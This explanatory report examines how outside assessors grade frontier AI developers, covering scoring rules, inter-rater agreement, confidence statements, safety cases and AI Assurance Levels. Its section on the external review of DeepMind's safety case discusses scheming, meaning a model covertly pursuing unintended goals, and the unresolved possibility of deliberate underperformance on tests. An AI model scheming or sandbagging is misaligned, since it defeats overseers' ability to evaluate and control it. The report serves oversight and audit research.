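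However, this tested whether the method can find problems, and it was a weak test of the ratings. The researchers designed the matrix partly from their interviews about the tagging tool and then applied it to the same tool. They did not collect data on the outcomes of either system, so the outcome half of the matrix went largely untested. They call the evidence exploratory. They also showed the method to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, who mostly thought it was sound and usable. Three warned that errors could arise, for example because assessors differ in skill or judgement. One thought the method was less applicable to general-purpose AI systems, the kind that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build.

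### Averages and weakest links

Suppose a developer gets 3 grade points, a B, on five of GuideLight's six practices, and 0 on its containment plan. Its average is (5 × 3 + 0) / 6 = 2.5, which is a C+ on the Future of Life Institute's scale, the same grade as the best company in the July Index. Under a weakest-link rule, the lowest mark sets the overall grade, so the developer gets a 0, or an F, the same grade as the worst company in that index.

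The rule for combining scores should depend on whether strength in one practice can make up for weakness in another. Monitoring is of little use if nobody has decided what to do when it detects an escaping model, so an average that lets good monitoring offset a missing containment plan is misleading. Other practices can replace each other. On some criteria, Stelling and colleagues give a developer full marks if either it or a third party does an evaluation well, taking the higher of the two scores. An average suits practices that each reduce the risk somewhat regardless of the others, such as programmes that pay outsiders to find different kinds of flaws.

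The rule can change who comes first. Stelling and colleagues averaged their four groups of criteria, but a weakest-link rule would use only the lowest of the four. For some of the developers, the two rules give these scores:

| Developer | Average of the four groups | Lowest of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
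| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

OpenAI overtakes Anthropic because OpenAI's marks are more even. xAI scores twice as high as Cohere under the average, but the two tie under the weakest-link rule because xAI's framework scored only 5% on treating risks.

The weakest-link rule becomes less useful as the assessor splits the subject into more criteria, because each added criterion can lower the grade but never raise it. All twelve developers scored 10% or less on finding previously unknown kinds of risk, so if the lowest of the 65 criteria set the whole grade, every developer would get 10% or less and readers would learn almost nothing about how they differ. Strict verdicts have a similar problem, since adding commitments makes a clean pass harder.

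A weakest-link rule is best reserved for a short list of practices that the assessor considers essential and names in advance. For everything else, an average is reasonable as long as the assessor publishes the lowest mark next to it. The Future of Life Institute publishes every domain grade, so readers can see that Anthropic's C+ includes a D+ for Existential Safety. Readers of a news report that gives only the overall grade would not see the D+.

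### Would other graders agree?

Different people applying the same criteria should reach similar grades, or else the grade depends too much on who gave it. Researchers usually test this by having people grade separately and measuring how often they match. Raw agreement can make the grading look more consistent than it is, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two graders each mark a practice "absent" 70% of the time and "present" 30% of the time. If they marked at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of practices. If they actually agree on 80%, they have achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa.

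Stelling and colleagues report no such statistic. One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team continued until disagreements were minimal. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it does not show what a separate team would have decided, and such a team might not find the same small differences between companies. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one from 25% to 50% would change the total by about 0.4 points, so three such changes could erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and they publish quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can check them.

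Checking the Index is harder because the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. An average of C could mean that everyone chose C or that half chose A and half chose F. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they might later work with, but the Institute could publish the spread of grades without names. The Institute also acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grading consistent.

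The reviewers' comments show at least one disagreement, over governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate and treated the lack of information as a gap. Others gave the companies some credit because nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there, though all three still got an F.

Differences between studies' ratings are hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas the Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall and slightly ahead on safety frameworks alone, where it got a C and Meta a C-. For that domain, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but its own reviewers did the grading. Several companies also revised their frameworks between the two studies, so the difference might reflect new documents, different graders or both.

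### Disclosure or practice?

All of these developer assessments rely mainly on public evidence, so they may reward good publicity. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns business customers that a strong score for disclosure or governance does not show how a model will behave, or resist attack, in a particular deployment. The Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

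The Institute sent companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Only five of the nine completed it, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes, and those five took the top five places in the Index. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and is itself one of the indicators. Z.ai, which answered, finished just 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

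The Index's grades depend on more than disclosure. Part of the Current Harms domain comes from benchmarks that outsiders run on the models and from incidents that journalists and courts have revealed. In that domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, Meta got a D- and xAI got an F, although neither Chinese company did better than Meta or xAI on Information Sharing. That order would be hard to explain if the Index measured only disclosure. The objection that ratings measure disclosure is stronger against GuideLight's assessment and the framework scores, which involve no testing of models.

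Some companies have replied to their grades. According to Inc. Russia, a Google spokesperson said GuideLight's report did not reflect the full range of the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk. OpenAI said it had used its process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline. Only OpenAI's reply gives outsiders anything specific to check, and GuideLight had already given the company credit for its past pauses.

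Mistral made a different complaint about the Index. In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company says the grading doesn't suit its approach of releasing open models that anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that the Institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey. His reply addresses missing evidence, but Mistral was complaining about the criteria. Mistral has a point, since a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But a lack of monitoring is a risk whatever causes it, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Mistral even though they also release open models. Mistral had also promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework and had not done so when Stelling and colleagues chose which companies to assess.

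Stelling and colleagues have a better answer to the general objection. They chose criteria that they believe developers should document in public, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. On this view, a developer with excellent but undisclosed practices deserves a low score because nobody outside can hold it to them. Assodigitale similarly says that GuideLight's marks show how far outsiders can verify a company's controls and do not establish that an undocumented control is missing.

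This is a good defence of the scores as measures of public accountability, but it does not justify reading them as a ranking of which company is safest, as many readers will. Graders could reduce the confusion by marking practices "not disclosed" instead of giving them a zero, and by publishing two totals, one that counts every undisclosed practice as absent and one that counts it as present. A wide gap between the totals would show that the ranking might change if the companies disclosed more.

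Developers also have a legal reason to avoid detailed commitments. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer cited by Inc. Russia, says that a company that breaks very specific published commitments could face claims of false advertising. California's law on advanced AI adds fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Vague wording lowers this risk, so a developer's lawyers may prefer it even though it also lowers the score that Stelling and colleagues would give. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but they consider this exposure part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

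### Larkfield's score

Larkfield kept 16 of its 20 commitments, so its simplest score is 80%. If the assessor gives half credit for the 3 that Larkfield partly kept, the score is (16 + 1.5) / 20 = 87.5%. Under a weakest-link rule, Larkfield gets the bottom grade because of the early release.

Both percentages are calculated with equal weights, so the early release counts no more than breaking any other commitment. If the assessor gave the testing commitment five times the weight of each of the others, the total weight would be 24, and the score with half credit would fall to 17.5 / 24, or about 73%. Larkfield would have good reason to object if the assessor chose that weight after learning which commitment the developer had broken.

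A grader who relied on public evidence would probably not have known about the early release, and might have given Larkfield's framework a high score for its 20 firm and detailed commitments. On the scale that Kim and colleagues propose, the result would depend on whether documents and interviews count as adequate access. If they do, Larkfield would probably get a 2 for the breach. If the assessor also needed system logs, Larkfield would get a 1, and the reader would not learn about the breach from the rating.

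The assessor also has to decide how to score the 4 commitments supported only by Larkfield's written statement. Counting them as kept gives 87.5%, and counting them as broken gives 67.5%. A customer who saw only the higher figure would not know that 20 percentage points of it depended on that statement.

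## How can an assessor state confidence that a safety claim is true?

An assessor can add a confidence statement, which is a statement of how sure the assessor is that a particular claim is true. This shows readers how much a finding depends on weak evidence. Readers can easily confuse the confidence with the claim, especially when the claim is about risk. "We have low confidence that the risk is low" sounds much like "we are confident that the risk is high", but the first means only that the assessor lacks good evidence that the risk is low. The risk may still be low, so the sensible next step might be another test. In the second case, the assessor has good evidence of danger, and the developer should probably withhold the model.

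Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare the assessor to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right about sunshine 19 times out of 20. The forecast is a claim about tomorrow, and the 95% confidence in it describes how reliable such forecasts are. A developer can make a weaker claim to gain more confidence in it. If it claims that its model poses no cyber risk at all, nobody will be very confident of this, but it is easier to support a claim that the chance of losses above a certain amount is below a certain percentage. Two developers' confidence figures are therefore comparable only if their claims are equally strong.

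### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence and medicine

*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to explain how likely an event is and, separately, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Their confidence may depend on their logic, their understanding of the topic, and the quantity and quality of their sources. They may not put a confidence label, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. An assessor who followed this rule might write, "The model probably cannot plan a cyberattack without expert help. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because we tested only one version."

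Under GRADE, a system that many medical guideline panels use, a panel rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately rates its recommendation as strong or weak. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence, for example if patients would probably die without it. Similarly, an assessor could strongly recommend delaying a release while being quite unsure that the model is dangerous, because a short delay would do far less harm than a catastrophe.

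However, likelihood and confidence are not completely independent. The National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgement is low. It calls this combination nonsensical, because an analyst with such poor evidence should not be almost certain. An assessor who calls a catastrophe "almost impossible" based on a few tests makes the same mistake.

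### Words, ranges and single numbers

Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, recalled in a 1964 essay that he and his colleagues had once agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Since the analysts themselves disagreed about what the phrase meant, their readers had little chance of knowing.

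ODNI now fixes the meaning of seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A table like this helps only readers who have it in front of them, so an assessor should print the range beside the word. The ranges can also be too wide for the decision. If a developer needs 70% confidence to proceed, "likely" doesn't settle whether it has met that threshold. A single number does, and other people can use it in calculations or check it against what happens later, but "72%" implies more precision than the assessor probably has. For most safety claims, a range the assessor chooses, such as 60–80%, is the better compromise.

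Labels for confidence have caused more trouble than labels for likelihood. According to NIU, most agencies agreed to use high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Senior officials complained that the statements were confusing. The 2015 rules were partly a response to those complaints, but the confusion continued. NIU's paper, which draws on information up to April 2019, sets out four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the levels, replace them, or leave them alone.

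Assessors of AI developers have no shared criteria at all, so they would have to publish their own with each report.

### Building confidence through a safety case

Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for critical systems in general. The developer first makes a positive case, connecting evidence to the main safety claim in steps as close to strict logic as possible. Then the developer and outside challengers look for "defeaters", doubts that could undermine the argument. Finally, someone has to decide whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

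A defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, to doubt the quality of its evidence, or to deny that the claim follows from that evidence. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the main one. A high probability elsewhere in the argument doesn't change this.

The worked example in the 2025 paper is a hypothetical developer's claim that it would take a model offline within seven days after a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack appears. The developer allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the model down. Each of these three claims has its own evidence and a side claim that the evidence is relevant, for instance that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. Another side claim is that there are no delays between the stages. One defeater is that attacks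 sometimes go undetected for weeks. Another is that executives under pressure to keep a profitable model online may ignore the shutdown protocol, even if the drill went well.

An assessor also needs to separate how strong the evidence is from how strongly they believe the claim. Someone who was already 90% sure of a claim will still be about 90% sure after seeing worthless evidence for it. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares the assessor's confidence before and after seeing the evidence. A second piece of evidence adds the most when it comes from a different kind of source. If a developer watches for new attacks on criminal chat forums and also through reports shared by companies' security teams, the reports are useful to the extent that they reveal attacks the forums don't.

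### Why long arguments lose confidence

Suppose a safety claim depends on ten steps that must all hold, and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the steps are independent, the assessor should be only about 60% confident that they all hold (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

If an assessor reports 95% confidence in each of ten steps in a safety case, confidence in the conclusion could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how often the steps fail together. Steps are often not independent, because the same team may have run several of the tests or made the same wrong assumption in each. The chance that at least one of the ten steps fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failure, 10 × 5% = 50%, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 50%. It is that low only if no two steps ever fail together, and it is 95% if all ten always fail together.

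Barrett and colleagues call the lower limit the "sum of doubts". They write that it assumes independence, but only the multiplication needs that assumption. They calculate both figures for the shutdown example, using invented probabilities:

| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side claim | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection takes at most one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision takes at most five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
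| Shutdown takes at most one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No time is lost between stages | – | 80% | 80% |

Multiplying the confidence levels in the last column gives about 17% confidence in this fragment. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the lower limit on confidence is zero. To reach 95% for this small fragment by either method, the assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. The full safety case would have many more parts, and for a catastrophic risk even 95% might not be enough.

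The 17% is the probability that every part of this argument holds, so it can understate confidence in the conclusion, which could still be true if one part failed. For example, if detection took two days but revision took only three, the developer would still meet its seven-day limit. The calculated confidence also drops when a developer spells out a hidden assumption, because this adds a step, even though it makes the argument easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the figure by hand to allow for this, but then the result depends on how generous the assessor is.

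A developer can raise confidence in a claim more by finding a second, independent argument for it than by improving the first. If each argument has a 60% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

The numbers are more useful for comparisons. In the shutdown example, Barrett and colleagues estimate that resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about executives would raise it only to 20%. The 17% is not a sound basis for a release decision, but the comparison suggests the developer should work on detection first.

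### Where the probabilities come from

The arithmetic needs a probability for each piece of evidence, and some of these are guesses about human behaviour, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. Barrett, Fox and their co-authors tried getting such estimates from a simulated panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which were given expert roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions posted on the forecasting site Metaculus after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

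They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a published safety-case template on cyber misuse. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs gave much the same answers. The researchers count this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose answers vary a great deal. But a method can repeat the same error every time, and the panel's 50 copies of one model probably share most of their blind spots. The nearly identical figures for such different doubts, from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators, are also suspicious.

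Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of putting numbers on confidence. In interviews with 19 practitioners, cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 viewed the practice negatively and only 1 positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise against relying on the absolute values.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues tested Assurance 2.0 on a real safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The case was Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

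The reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents, including the safety case, DeepMind's safety framework and the model card. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Bloomfield was a co-author, so the project had expert guidance on the method but was not a neutral test of it.

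Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, and built its own model of the system because DeepMind had not published one. The team's model had 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls and human supervisors. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model at the centre of the system. They also mapped ways the language model could cause severe harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the original case fails.

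Some of the reviewers' concerns were about exactly what DeepMind had claimed. The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, including losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths. It covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. The strength of the claim also varied. The abstract described the models as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, but the diagram of the argument left out that doubt and stated that the model "could not" cause it.

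The most serious objection was to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found little support for the premise beyond an analogy with human employees, and they offered two counter-examples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike case alone refutes the premise as worded. DeepMind could still argue that sabotage is harder than an accident, because a saboteur has to find a harmful change that also looks innocent, but it would need evidence of how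 much harder.

Barrett and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence on a five-point scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. They asked how much more likely the test results were if a claim was true than if it was false. The results gave moderate confirmation that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tests. They gave only weak confirmation that it lacked those abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. Barrett and colleagues considered giving numbers, but decided against it because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

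This scale measures what the evidence adds, so "weak confirmation" does not mean that the claim is probably false. The reviewers never stated how confident they were in the main claim. They held that a confidence figure is normally most useful once the logic is sound and the defeaters are resolved, and DeepMind's case had not reached that point. Withholding the figure was reasonable, much like a financial auditor's disclaimer, but it left readers without an overall judgement of whether the model was safe.

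The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, but acknowledged that it might have been only a research exercise. If it was, the absence of some documents is a less serious flaw. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

Their advice to other reviewers is mostly about forming independent opinions. Reviewers should decide which parts of a case are weakest before they read the developer's own assessment, and should work alone before discussing their views as a group. They should then ask the developer how confident it is in the main claim, or at least which parts it considers weakest, and find out what decision the safety case supports and how long it remains valid. The two people who weighed the evidence formally found that doing so helped their thinking but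 that the outputs were "not directly useful", so the team recommends it only if time permits. Many of the main concerns had already appeared in the first unstructured reading. With closer contact with the developer, the team could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information, which would have saved much of the four person-months of work.

### Should assessors state confidence?

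Readers tend to assume that an assessor is sure if the assessor doesn't state a confidence level. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this complaint about developers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed five safety frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025 and found that none provided for assigning probabilities. They inserted words such as "we believe" and "we assess" into the companies' sentences to show what was missing. A safeguard for models that "pose" a severe risk becomes a safeguard for models that the company assesses to pose one, and the reader notices that the company might have missed some. Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numbers, even if they are guesses, so that others can criticise the numbers.

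The same reasoning applies to outside assessors. If an assessor reports only a verdict of "complied", readers cannot tell whether the finding is based on system logs or on a signature. Adding a confidence statement lets them tell the difference and helps the next assessor identify the findings that most need checking.

Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers do not commonly grade compliance by level of confidence. A developer's board, used to clean or qualified audit opinions, might not know what to do with "70% confident". But a board can learn to read a new format, especially if the assessor and developer agree in advance what the developer will do at each confidence level.

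Checking an assessor's calibration is a bigger problem. If only 80% of the claims an assessor makes with 90% confidence are true, it still has about a 21% chance of being right on at least 18 out of 20. Revealing the overconfidence would take a long record of claims that someone later checked, and for rare disasters such a record hardly exists. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that each of ten models will cause no catastrophe, when the true risk is 5% per model. If the risks are independent, there is about a 60% chance that no catastrophe happens and the assessor appears to have been right. Confidence in ordinary compliance claims is much easier to test, because a later audit with better access can establish whether the developer kept a particular promise. Assessors should build their records on these claims first, though good calibration on compliance does not guarantee good judgement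 about catastrophes.

Companies and critics can also quote selectively. A company could quote "moderate confirmation" from the DeepMind review and leave out that it applied only to performance on the tests, while a critic could quote "weak confirmation" as if it meant that the model was dangerous. ODNI's rule that likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences makes this easier, because anyone can quote the likelihood and drop the confidence. Assessors could require by contract that developers publish the two together, but they could not bind critics or journalists in this way. Careful wording can help, since "we do not know whether the risk is low" is harder to misrepresent than "we have low confidence that the risk is low".

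### Larkfield's confidence statements

Larkfield's assessor could report its findings like this:

| Commitments | Judgement | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Larkfield kept them | High: documents or interviews support its account |
| 4 | Larkfield probably kept them | Low: its written statement is the only evidence |
| 3 | Larkfield partly kept them | High: documents and interviews |
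| 1 | Larkfield broke it | High: it released the model before the required test was finished |

The second row needs both parts, because readers could mistake "low confidence" alone for suspicion of a breach. The assessor also has to define "high", because it did not inspect any system logs. "High" could fairly mean that evidence beyond the developer's own statement supports the judgement and nothing the assessor found contradicts it.

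An example with invented numbers shows why a signature deserves so little weight. Suppose the assessor starts with a 70% probability that Larkfield kept any given commitment. If Larkfield would always sign for a commitment it had kept, and would sign 90% of the time for one it had broken, a signature raises that probability only to 72% (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9)). If supporting documents or interviews would turn up 95% of the time for a kept commitment and 10% of the time for a broken one, finding them raises it to about 96%. The assessor has counted 16 commitments as kept, 12 based on documents or interviews and 4 on a signature alone, and should expect that Larkfield kept about 14.4 of them (12 × 0.96 + 4 × 0.72).

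Larkfield will want to announce that it kept or probably kept 16 of its 20 commitments. That is accurate, but it omits the fourth row and the word "low". The customer who saw only a score of 87.5% would now have reason to ask for records on the 4 doubtful commitments. The table would not help that customer judge how dangerous Larkfield's models are, because the assessor never tested them and so has no basis for stating any level of confidence about their danger.

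## What does an assurance level tell the reader?

An assurance level describes how thoroughly an assessor examined something, and so how far a reader can rely on the conclusion. It does not rate the developer, so an assessor who spent a year inside a company with full access could conclude, with high assurance, that its safeguards are poor.

The assurance level matters most when the assessor found nothing wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in five has a serious gap between its written policies and what its staff do, and that the assessor never reports a gap that isn't there. If an examination would catch such a gap only 10% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance that the developer has one from 20% to about 18% (0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8)). If the examination would catch it 70% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 7%. A finding of failure depends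 much less on the level, because an assessor with a dated record of a broken promise can prove the failure without a year of access.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditing standards recognise two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, of which reasonable is the higher. An audit of a company's annual accounts provides reasonable assurance, while interim accounts often get a lighter examination, called a review, that provides limited assurance. In a review, the accountant mostly asks managers questions and looks for figures that seem out of line. In an audit, the accountant also tests the company's controls and checks its records against outside evidence, for instance by asking customers to confirm what they owe.

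After a review, the accountant writes that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. After an audit, the accountant writes that "in our opinion" the accounts are fair, or gives one of the three less favourable opinions. Readers can easily mistake the review wording for an opinion that the accounts are fair. Someone who had checked nothing could truthfully write the same words, so their value depends entirely on how thoroughly the accountant checked.

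### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues found two levels too few for AI developers and proposed four, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). This table condenses their descriptions:

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access** | Several versions of the model, through the interface that customers' software uses; an organisation chart; management's written statements | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; staff in several departments | All models, including their weights; training data; internal messages about safety | Tamper-evident logs from all the company's computing; inspections at short notice |
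| **Methods** | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; brief attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Repeating some of the company's tests; checking that the tested model is the one in use; comparing decisions with policy | Automated monitoring of models and computing; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Verifying the hardware itself; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
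| **Can detect** | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| **Cannot detect** | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Wholly new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
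| **Example conclusion** | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | The auditor repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | The auditor can see all major training runs, and computing records show no undisclosed run above an agreed size | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
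| **Estimated cost** | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| **Expected readiness** | Already possible in January 2026 | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels depend on significant investment starting soon. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

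As the level rises, the auditor takes less on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor assumes only that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors involved is honest and competent. AAL-4 is supposed to hold up even against determined, well-funded cheating. Brundage and colleagues took that standard from arms control because they think governments may one day need it to check an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

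The example conclusions follow the accountants' pattern. At AAL-1 the auditor reports finding no evidence of a problem, and from AAL-2 upwards the auditor confirms a claim. But the four examples concern different things, from one model's hacking ability to a company's computing records, so they aren't the same claim made with increasing confidence.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer of frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than about a year behind the best available. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those that in the past year have built a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. They don't give more specific recommendations because the right level depends on how serious a mistaken conclusion would be.

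### Judging a company by one part

The levels are partly a measure of how well an audit rules out abstraction errors, the mistakes that come from judging a whole company by one part of it. Brundage and colleagues describe four:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the best-behaved product and takes it as typical. For example, a public chatbot might refuse to help with hacking while a version built for one large customer has weaker safeguards.
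- **Configuration drift.** The developer changes the system after the audit. It might keep the same model but connect it to a tool that can run code, or relax the filter that blocks dangerous requests.
- **Unsafe combinations.** Each part is safe but the whole is not. A model might refuse a harmful request made in one message, yet help someone who splits it into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts.
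- **Boundary mismatch.** The auditor checks the protections around the product but not those around the company's secrets. A thief who steals the model's weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

An AAL-1 auditor can rule out only some of these errors, and conclusions about the company's processes apply only to how it used them on the audited system. At AAL-2, the auditor looks at more of the company's systems and checks that the tested model is the one customers are using, which addresses some configuration drift. Starting at AAL-3, everything the company does is within the audit's scope by default.

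These errors are a good reason to examine whole companies instead of individual models, an approach Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the case for in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. However, a wider examination can be less reliable. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, says that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several systems working together, adds more sources of variation to the result. In the same report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test.

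If they are right, more time and access will not always produce the confidence that the levels' names suggest. An auditor could spend three years inside a company running tests that don't predict what its models do in the world. Brundage and colleagues accept part of this, since they want auditors to establish that their tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and they list unknown weaknesses in the best available safety techniques among the doubts that remain at AAL-3. But the level rises with effort and access even if the tests are poor.

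### What has happened since January 2026

No assessor appears to have published an assessment that states an AAL. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes the lowest level as roughly matching current practice, but this overstates current practice. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January that evaluators often had only days to work and rarely if ever saw a model's written reasoning, and their AAL-1 includes access to that reasoning. Many outside assessments would therefore have fallen short of AAL-1. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was an exception.

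The expected date for AAL-2 has passed, but there is little evidence that audits at that level have become normal. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that outside evaluators often lack resources and have limited visibility into how developers build their models.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage founded, has begun to work on the access problem. It launched with the proposal for the four levels. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that it plans pilot projects to show what is possible and does not mainly intend to carry out audits itself. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that AVERI ran in July and August with Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

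The pilot aimed to let assessors test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. An assessor who tests a model through the developer's interface reveals the test questions, and the developer could then train later models on them. The assessor could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers almost never hand over their models' weights. In the pilot, Google put its model's weights and AVERI put its test questions into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an organisation that creates AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, which describes the software behind the pilot, neither assessor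 could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers.

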